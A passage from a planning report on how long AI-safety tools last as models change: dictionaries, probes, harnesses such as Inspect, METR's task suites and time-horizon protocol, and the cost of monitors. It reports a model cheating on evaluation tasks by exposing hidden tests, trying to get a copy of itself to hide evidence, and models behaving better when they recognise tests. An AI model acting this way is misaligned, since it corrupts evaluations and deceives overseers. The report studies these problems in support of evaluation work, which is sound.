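| Model attached later | Variation explained, relative to the model's own dictionary |
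|---|---|
| Each of the original four, left out in turn | 97% to 98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 101% |

The Qwen3.5 result is encouraging because three quarters of that model's layers use a different kind of attention from the original four models. The result also depended on having the new model select features alone half the time during training. Without that, the score fell below 50% when the model ran alone.

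Few of the shared labels were good, but the good ones transferred reasonably well. About 17% reached a clarity of 0.9 on at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four. The same feature did not always have the same effect in each model, and scores for how well its effect on the output matched its concept correlated at only 0.48 between models. So a label that describes when a feature is active may transfer to another model, but a claim about what happens when someone turns the feature up needs a new test there.

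SharedSAE is the closest of these methods to a dictionary that a team could hand over for use on future models. Nobody has shown that it works on models much larger than 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it only on English text and mainly at one depth in each model. Attaching a new model requires running the original models on the same text, so the team would have to archive those models too.

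A newer method gives all models the same feature directions, not just the same list of features. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, combine one shared dictionary with a private one for each model. The shared dictionary explained 54% of the variation on average, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. They tested only vision models (ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt), so a team working on language models can't yet base a plan on it.

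### The technique can go out of date too

By the time Google DeepMind's interpretability team released its second suite, it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The team had explained why in March 2025. It had tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, and probes built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. If a dictionary is no better at a practical task than a tool that needs much less compute, improving dictionaries is a less attractive research goal.

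This fits the AuditBench results covered earlier, where dictionaries helped an AI investigator little overall. McDougall and colleagues also say that finding practical tasks on which to compare dictionaries with simple methods is still an open problem, and that there is no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality. Without that consensus, it is hard to write an acceptance test for a dictionary.

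The argument for releasing the suite anyway is that outside researchers would use it and can't afford 110 petabytes of storage themselves. McDougall and colleagues say they were encouraged by the quality of others' work with the first suite. Unlike a probe, a dictionary can also suggest explanations nobody had thought of. The team is less excited about designing new kinds of dictionaries but remains interested in using them to debug strange behavior and trace how a model arrives at an answer. Alibaba's work on Qwen-Scope shows that another large developer still finds dictionaries worth building.

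These arguments are much weaker for a small team with two years. Google DeepMind already had the training code, the storage system and the first suite's settings, and it kept most of those settings for the second suite, including the learning rate and batch size. The method therefore transferred from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but Google DeepMind still had to train new dictionaries.

The second suite also shows how much the tools changed in under 17 months. It uses Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind says fixes certain flaws found in the first suite, and it has transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes. The first suite had only one set of transcoders, for the smallest Gemma 2 model. A transcoder imitates the calculation inside part of a layer instead of copying its activations. Google DeepMind now recommends transcoders over ordinary dictionaries for tracing how a model reaches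 an answer, but still recommends ordinary dictionaries for finding features linked to a behavior. A standard dictionary trained in 2024 would therefore have become outdated for some purposes even if Gemma 2 were still the newest model.

Other tools now compete for the same users. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Chanin's dictionary, also offers Circuit Tracer, which follows a model's calculations. It has added Natural Language Autoencoders and the Assistant Axis, both marked as new. One part of a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, so the user reads a sentence instead of a list of numbered features. Another part rebuilds the activation from that description.

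But the newer tool is still tied to a model. The natural-language autoencoder that Kim and colleagues used reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. They tried it on other models by converting those models' activations through the shared space, then had a classifier guess from each description which of nine categories the original text belonged to. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 84.9% for OLMo. A team that switches to a newer technique is therefore less likely to build a tool nobody wants, but it still faces the risk that the model changes.

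### When to train one

The choice depends on what the team needs and what other people have already published.

| What the team needs | What to try first |
|---|---|
| To detect one known property | A probe |
| To explore a model that has a published dictionary | That dictionary, with labels retested |
| To explore a fine-tuned version of such a model | The same dictionary, trained further on a few million tokens |
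| To explore an open model that has no dictionary | A new dictionary for one layer |
| To trace calculations through many layers | Published transcoders, even if that means choosing an older model |

Training from scratch makes sense only in the fourth case, and only if people are likely to keep studying the model after the dictionary is ready. The team should also have a question that a probe can't answer, such as which features change when it trains the model to be agreeable, since nobody knows in advance which features to look for. Detecting requests for malware doesn't require a dictionary, because the team could label some prompts and fit a probe.

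The team can limit the risk by running a pilot. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, on 4 billion tokens, half the usual amount. Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for dictionaries with 65,536 features. Storing the activations for 2 billion tokens from one layer of a model like Gemma 2 9B takes 13 TiB at 2 bytes per number, the precision Kim and colleagues used.

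The pilot should test the dictionary on the job it is meant to do. If the purpose is to help auditors find hidden flaws, the team can give some auditors the dictionary and others only a chat window, and have both groups examine models with planted flaws. If the auditors with the dictionary find 9 flaws in 20 attempts and the others find 8, the pilot gives no good reason to pay for more layers, and the team can spend the remaining money on something else. If they find 16 and the others find 8, a larger dictionary may be worthwhile, provided the target model will still matter when the dictionary is finished.

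## Check how harnesses, task sets and protocols wear out

Harnesses, task sets and protocols contain no part of any model, so they should keep working when a new model replaces an old one. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, builds all three and publishes its repairs. Since 2023 it has replaced its harness, revised its main task set twice and corrected its best-known protocol. Planners can use this record to estimate roughly how long each kind of output lasts. But METR tests the most capable models, which probably wear out these outputs fastest.

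### The parts of a model-neutral harness

A harness can test many models if it keeps the model separate from the rest of the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, only the model interface, which sends prompts and collects answers, needs an adapter for each company's API. The tasks, tools, scorer and log can stay the same, and so can the sandbox, where the model can run code without reaching the machine that runs the test.

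One of the UK AI Security Institute's examples tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. In one story, several people enter and leave rooms, Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry, and the model has to predict where Hannah will look for it. A few lines of code combine the stories with three steps for the model (reason, answer, criticize the answer) and a scorer that uses a model to grade the answer. The code doesn't specify the model under test, so a tester can run the same file on next year's model by changing one setting.

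### Keep the harness running

Inspect has lasted well so far. It is more than two years old, since METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) describes it as a working tool in August 2024. The UK AI Security Institute now offers over 200 ready-made evaluations for it.

It has also needed frequent updates. The UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September, an increase of 47 version numbers in 129 days, or about one every three days. The institute still labels the software a beta.

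The UK AI Security Institute's list of changes shows two kinds of fault. Some come from outside, as when streamed responses that passed through the sandbox began to fail with newer versions of the library that programs use to call OpenAI's models. A fault like this is easy to notice because runs stop with an error.

Other faults let a run finish but leave its record incomplete. One fix stopped agents' commands from bypassing recording and output checks. Another restored test items that went missing when users read a log back. A safety team should worry more about these faults, because a missing command could be the harmful one. After every upgrade, the team can run a few tasks with a known sequence of actions and check that each action appears in the log.

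A team can freeze the harness at one version to keep its results comparable, but a frozen version misses later fixes and will eventually fail to connect to a new model.

### When users move to another harness

A harness can lose its users while it still works. In 2023, METR built its own harness, Vivaria, along with a format for describing tasks, the METR Task Standard. METR later moved to Inspect, even though in 2024 Vivaria could do several things that Inspect could not, such as limiting how much an agent spent and restarting a run from an earlier point. In its *Vivaria* documentation, METR recommends that new projects consider Inspect and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features.

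The notice gives no reason for the move. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* why it replaced its own framework with Inspect. It argued that organizations were solving the same problems separately, such as building secure sandboxes, and that converting its tests to partners' frameworks had been painful. These reasons would apply to almost any small team. Unless a new harness does something Inspect can't, a team with two years would do better to write an extension for Inspect, since others already maintain the rest.

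METR checked whether the move changed its results by running five models on the same tasks in both harnesses. For each model, METR (2026) reported the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
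| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty range, which for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20 hours. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because Vivaria's prompts and setup suited them slightly better.

METR also lost some of its history in the move, because it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the way they call tools. METR left out others because they were far from the frontier when they came out. Developers had also retired two models that METR had already run on the new tasks with the old harness. A team that plans to switch should run both harnesses on the same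 models while it can still get access to them.

### Check how much the harness affects the score

A harness that runs without faults can still give a misleading score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

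With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
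|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, but the gap between the adapter and the standard harness is still 36 points when both run at maximum effort. The harness mattered more than the effort setting: Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

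OpenAI had already found a similar effect with its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement but leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved.

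The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer using OpenAI's features would get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

Other tests have found little difference between harnesses. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI optimize for their models. It repeatedly drew random samples of the results and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

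These commercial tools are designed to be used with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, even though there was no user to answer. METR also had to rescore some runs because its scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

The harness seems to matter most when it lacks something the model relies on, such as access to the model's earlier reasoning. If developers train models to rely more on such features, a neutral harness without them will understate each new generation's performance by more. The evidence comes from only one benchmark and two OpenAI models, but the team can run a simple check on each new model. It can try a sample of its tasks with both its own harness and the developer's recommended setup, then investigate any large difference in scores.

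### Replace tasks that are too easy or faulty

A task set stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of it. This is called saturation, and on the hardest sets it has recently taken between a few months and just over a year.

- **ARC-AGI-3.** ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra came out 133 days after GPT-5.5, and even its lower score was 62.7%.
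- **FrontierMath Tier 4.** The best model solved about 5% of these research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated.

The corrected set was needed because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty tasks are a separate problem from easy ones, and they can hide saturation. If a model fails only the faulty tasks, its score levels off below 100%, and the test still appears able to measure further progress.

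SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had this fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. In July it stopped supporting another set, SWE-bench Pro.

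METR found many faults in its own tasks too. Its first suite had 170 tasks. For the second, released in January 2026, it removed 15 of them and changed 53, so 40% of the original tasks needed removal or repair within about ten months. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, and loopholes that a model could exploit to pass. Some changes only corrected the estimate of how long a task would take a person.

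METR also added 73 tasks, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement didn't last. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already called the new suite "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take that long.

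When so few tasks are hard enough, a handful can decide the result. METR (2026) recalculated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 without the tasks it had published, about 15% of the suite, and the figure fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Five long research tasks accounted for almost all of the model's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the published tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of work. Either way, five tasks had a large effect on a figure that many people read as a general measure of ability.

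The obvious fix is to write harder tasks, but these take longer to check and time. METR measured people's times for only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If a team adds 20 tasks that take an expert 40 hours each, and has three experts complete each one, it needs 2,400 hours of expert work before it tests any model. That is more than one person works in a year.

METR has now added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that a program can't score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November 2026 update. Newsroom America's report on it, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged the results and found none useful. Models also did worse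 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Open-ended tasks therefore leave room to measure progress, but people have to grade the answers again for each new model. A planner should budget for grading every model the team expects to test. If a task suite lasts about ten months, as METR's first one did, a two-year program should plan for two revisions.

### Why safety tests fail differently

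A nearly perfect score on a test of ability suggests that the test has become too easy. On a safety test, the same score may mean that the model is safe, or that it behaves well because it recognizes the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share $q$ of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is

$$m = r(1 - q)$$

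Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and on tests it doesn't recognize, but never on tests it does. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 8%. If its successor behaves no better in real use but recognizes 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1%, and the team would wrongly report an eightfold improvement.

METR says in its progress report that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. METR gives no measured rate, so a planner can't use this statement to set $q$ in the formula. Recognition probably varies a lot between models. GPT-5's messages to a nonexistent user in Codex suggested to METR that the model hadn't realized it was in an automated test.

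The newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed more situational awareness. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behavior. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A team that relies on a safety test alone could easily take the same drop as a sign that the models had become safer.

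One partial check is to give the model two versions of each situation, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If the model behaves worse in the realistic version, the original score is too favorable. If it behaves the same in both, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both as tests.

METR is exploring several fixes. It may build highly realistic simulations, although it doesn't know whether that is feasible, and may study how companies could investigate incidents in real use. It is also trying to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, by reading its written reasoning or training probes on its activations.

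The last two repairs make a safety test depend more on the particular model. A probe for test recognition has to fit the model's current weights, and written reasoning helps only if the developer shares it and hasn't trained the model to hide its intentions in it. A team planning a transferable safety benchmark may therefore need some model-specific work to know whether its scores are valid. This is one of the better arguments for funding a probe, provided the team can refit it for each model it tests.

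### How a protocol can outlast its tasks

METR's time-horizon method shows how a protocol can stay useful after its tasks and harness wear out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this four-step method to express a model's ability in human working time.

1. Have skilled people complete each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. For two people who take 2 and 8 hours, this is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where nobody has completed a task, use an expert's estimate.
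2. Run the model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the length of task at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The predicted chance is 80% for a task of half an hour, 50% for 2 hours and 20% for 8 hours. If $\beta$ is 2, the curve is steeper, and the chance is still 80% for a task of one hour.

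A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every 2-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

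The four steps don't specify a model, harness or task set, so METR could change all three and keep the method. When it moved to the 228-task suite, the new estimates mostly fell within the old uncertainty ranges. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every 196 days with either suite, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

The later trend and the results for some models did change. The doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A strict rule for choosing tasks would have made the two suites easier to compare, but METR had never set one.

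### Where the protocol came under strain

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a larger problem in June 2026 by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same simple harness. In one task, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

The four steps don't settle how to count such a run, and the choice made a large difference.

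| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding without cheating in three runs, failing in two and cheating in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five runs. When the cheating happens on the longest tasks, this choice moves the end of the curve with the least other data. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no results for several of those tasks.

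METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its standard rule gives a usable number but assumes that a model that cheated would otherwise have failed. Before the first run, someone who writes a similar protocol should decide how to treat cheating and set a limit on how much is acceptable. Above that limit, the tester would report that the test didn't produce a reliable result.

Saturation also makes the other choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR found that its software had been mistakenly penalizing steep curves. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

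Failures on very easy tasks can unexpectedly raise a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

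In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that comparing horizons can mislead because, in results for 26 models, tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A more flexible curve than METR's predicted results better, and Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons.

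How well the measure reflects real work is also disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the measure greatly overstates the length of research tasks AI can complete in practice. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. This objection is stronger against using the horizon to forecast the automation of whole jobs than against using the method to compare two models on the same tasks.

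Most of these problems take fairly little work to fix. METR keeps its raw results, so it could correct the software mistake for every model without running any of them again. Fithian could also test a different curve on the existing data. A team writing a protocol should publish the result of each run, because neither the correction nor the test would be possible with only a final score.

Other protocols can fail because the people in them change their behavior. METR ran a randomized trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, who did some tasks with AI and some without. In the follow-up study, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the results probably understated how much AI helped. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define. A better harness or better tasks would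 not have prevented these problems. METR now considers the method unreliable and is changing it.

### How long each output lasted

On this evidence, protocols last longest, followed by harnesses and then task sets. The table compares them with the probes and dictionaries covered earlier.

| Output | Time before repair | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (METR's time horizon) | About 12 months to the March 2026 correction | A new analysis of stored results |
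| Harness | Days or weeks for small faults in Inspect; two to three years before METR replaced Vivaria | Regular code fixes, and eventually a move to another harness |
| Task set (METR's suites) | About 10 months between versions, though the second was too easy for a leading model after about 3 | Harder tasks, with checks and new human times |
| Feature dictionary (Gemma Scope) | Over 7 months for the first suite and under 6 for the second, until a newer Gemma came out | New training and new labels |
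| Probe | Until the next fine-tuning update, sometimes only weeks | A quick refit on stored prompts and a new threshold |

A harness ranks below a protocol because it needs someone to maintain it. If nobody does, an API change may break it, whereas people can still follow a written protocol after its authors have moved on.

Task sets don't last much longer than dictionaries, which weakens the usual argument for transferable work, but they cover many more models while they last. The 26 models in Fithian's analysis all have results on the same 228 tasks, while a probe or dictionary normally works for one model and perhaps its close relatives. A worn-out task set also keeps more of its value. METR carried 102 of its original 170 tasks into the second suite unchanged, and people's times on those tasks remain valid for future models.

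The ranking is less certain for safety tests. METR could tell within months that its ability tests had become too easy, because models were passing them. But a safety test may stop working as soon as a model learns to recognize it, and its scores could keep improving for years afterward.

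## Compare the options over the length of the program

A planner who knows roughly how long each output lasts can make a first comparison of whole programs using two totals. The first is coverage, the number of months in which users have a working output for their current model. The second is the work needed to provide that coverage, in team-months.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 24 months and is choosing between two plans. All the inputs below are assumptions, and a real team should replace them with its own.

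- Under plan A, the team builds each model-specific output by hand in six months.
- Under plan B, the team spends eight months on a pipeline: labeled prompts, code that collects activations and fits the output, and a set of tests. The pipeline then produces an output for any new model in one month.
- The target model comes out on the day the program starts, and an output is worthless once a newer model replaces its target.
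- The whole team works on one thing at a time.

If a new model replaces the target every nine months, the plans work out as follows.

| Model in use | Plan A output ready | Months covered | Plan B output ready | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 9 | Month 6 | 3 | None | 0 |
| Months 9 to 18 | Month 15 | 3 | Month 10 | 8 |
| Months 18 to 24 | Month 24 | 0 | Month 19 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | | 13 |

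Plan B skips the first model because the output for that model would be ready in month 9, just as the next model arrives. Plan A takes 18 team-months (3 × 6), and plan B takes 10 (8 + 1 + 1).

The same steps give the totals for other rates of replacement.

| Target replaced every | Plan A coverage | Plan A work | Plan B coverage | Plan B work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 24 | 10 | 13 |
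| 9 months | 6 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 18 months | 12 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Never | 18 | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The table overstates the work plan A needs if the model is replaced every 9 or 18 months. In those cases, plan A's last output arrives on the day the program ends, so the team could skip it and save six team-months without losing any coverage. With replacement every 18 months, plan A would then provide 12 months of coverage for 6 team-months of work, compared with 14 months of coverage for 10 team-months under plan B.

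To find the break-even point, suppose one replacement comes in month *T*, somewhere between 18 and 23. Plan A covers the time from month 6 to *T*, and its second output comes too late to count. Plan B covers the time from month 9 to *T*, then from one month after *T* to the end:

$$A = T - 6 \qquad\qquad B = (T - 9) + (23 - T) = 14$$

The two are equal when *T* is 20. With these inputs, the pipeline provides more coverage if the target lasts less than 20 months, and building by hand provides more if it lasts longer.

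Building *n* outputs takes 6*n* team-months by hand and 8 + *n* with the pipeline. These are equal at *n* = 1.6, so the pipeline takes less total work if the team builds two or more outputs.

### If the pipeline breaks once

Plan B assumes that the pipeline works on every new model. Suppose instead that the first replacement has an architecture the code can't read, and the team needs three months to fix it.

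| Target replaced every | Plan A coverage | Plan A work | Plan B coverage | Plan B work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| 18 months | 12 | 12 | 11 | 13 |

One break lowers the break-even replacement interval from 20 months to 11. With replacement every 11 months, both plans provide 10 months of coverage. Plan A covers the periods from month 6 to month 11 and from month 17 to month 22. Plan B covers the periods from month 9 to month 11, month 15 to month 22, and month 23 to month 24.

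So the choice between the plans can depend more on how often the pipeline breaks than on how fast it runs. Plan B is better for a target that developers replace every few months, even with a three-month repair, but a single repair of that length makes building by hand better for a target that lasts a year or more. A team that proposes a pipeline should run it on at least two model families before promising an output a month.

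### The price of portability

The team could also avoid rebuilding by choosing a separate text classifier, which doesn't depend on the guarded model's weights. It takes more compute to run than a probe, which reuses the guarded model's computation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained several monitors to catch prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Their 2025 paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compares four separate classifiers of different sizes with monitors that reuse the guarded model's own activations. The table gives each monitor's estimated extra computation as a share of what the guarded model uses.

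| Monitor | Extra computation | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% | Worst of the four |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% | |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | Best of the four |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.1%* | Worse than the extra-small classifier |
| Probe, running average | 0.1%* | Between small and medium |
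| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between small and medium |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About the same as large |

The starred figures are illustrative because the true ones depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The running-average probe scores each token, averages recent scores and reports the highest average. The probe with an added question appends a question about whether the conversation is harmful, then reads the activations at the end of the added text. The last monitor is a copy of the model's final layer, retrained as a classifier.

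On these figures, a text classifier that detects about as well as the running-average probe needs 20 to 90 times as much computation. But both shares are small, so whether the saving matters depends on how much the user spends running the model.

Suppose a team-month costs $50,000, a new model arrives every nine months, and refitting the probe takes one team-month each time. Refitting then costs about $67,000 a year. Compared with the small classifier, the probe saves 1.9% of the cost of running the model, so it pays for itself if the company spends more than about $3.5 million a year on running the model. Compared with the medium classifier, it pays for itself above about $750,000 a year. A large developer easily spends more than both amounts. A university group or a small company may not, in which case the portable classifier is cheaper as well as simpler.

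This calculation leaves out the work of keeping the text classifier up to date. It also assumes that the two monitors hold up equally well against attackers, which the 2025 experiments did not test. The people who wrote the attack prompts were attacking other models and did not know about the probes.

In one of the later, more demanding tests, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier, and the system then uses both scores to determine whether to block. The attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The system needs about a fortieth as much computation as running a text classifier on every conversation.

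The combination also gives a team something to fall back on when the model changes. The cost of a two-stage system is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first monitor, $C_2$ the cost of the second, and $f$ the share of conversations that reach the second. With a probe at 0.1%, a large classifier at 25% and 5.5% of conversations passed on, the cost is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5% of the guarded model's computation.

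After an update, the team can send every conversation to the classifier while it refits the probe. If that takes 30 days out of every 270, the average overhead rises from 1.5% to about 4.1%, still far below the 25% for using the classifier all the time. Users are protected throughout, provided the classifier is good enough alone. For a developer, this arrangement is probably better than using either monitor alone.

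### The case for model-specific work

Coverage leaves out several reasons for tying work to a particular model.

The most direct argument for model-specific work is that it can protect people who use a system now. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that helped the company put monitors into Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that will work on the models of 2028 does not stop attacks this year. But in both cases the developer's own staff did the work, with access to the weights and the traffic. An outside team can make the same argument only if a developer has agreed to use what it builds.

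Model-specific work can also be the only way to find out whether a method works. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe design through experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They found it worked best when they averaged the scores of neighboring tokens and trained mainly on the tokens that looked most harmful. They then used the design on Sonnet 4.5.

This is a good reason to include a real model in almost any project, but a weaker reason to make the fitted probe the main deliverable, since the lasting result was the design. It is also a reason to use more than one model, because a method tested on only one may depend on that model's peculiarities.

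A third reason is that researchers can build on one another's work when they study the same model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents find features in a dictionary. It used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope dictionary, both from 2024, and took its reference answers from features people had already examined on Neuronpedia. Nobody had to train a dictionary for the experiment, and other teams can repeat it on the same model.

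But the benefit depends on other people choosing the same model, so a new dictionary for a model that few people study adds little to this shared body of work. A team that finds the argument convincing should usually build on the work for a model that already has tools and published results, even if that model is old.

Some people may also think that the current model is among the last that safety work can influence. One version of this idea follows from a plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes in order to criticize. Under the plan, developers make sure that one generation of AI agents isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. They then use those agents to help check the next generation, which helps check the one after that. A hidden fault in the first generation could spoil every later check, so work on that generation would matter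 far more than work on its successors.

Bowkis and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about model-specific tools, and the conclusion holds only if the team picks the right model. Suppose the crucial moment is equally likely to come in any month of the two-year program, and developers replace the target model every nine months. Plan A then has a 25% chance of having a working output at that moment (6 months of 24), and plan B has a 54% chance (13 of 24). Plan A does better only if the moment comes between months 6 and 9. Someone who expects a critical model but doesn't know which one it will be has more reason to prefer the pipeline.

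Finally, a model-specific output may take little work to repair. Duan's experiments with retraining and realignment support this for probes after fine-tuning, but not for feature dictionaries or new architectures. A permanent team at a developer has the prompts and access needed for repairs. A fixed-term team will have disbanded, so its users can repair a probe easily only if the team hands over the prompts, code and instructions with it.

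Together, these arguments make a good case for model-specific work inside a developer or on a widely studied open model. For an outside team working on a closed model, most of the arguments depend on an agreement with the developer.

### Whether AI agents make rebuilding nearly free

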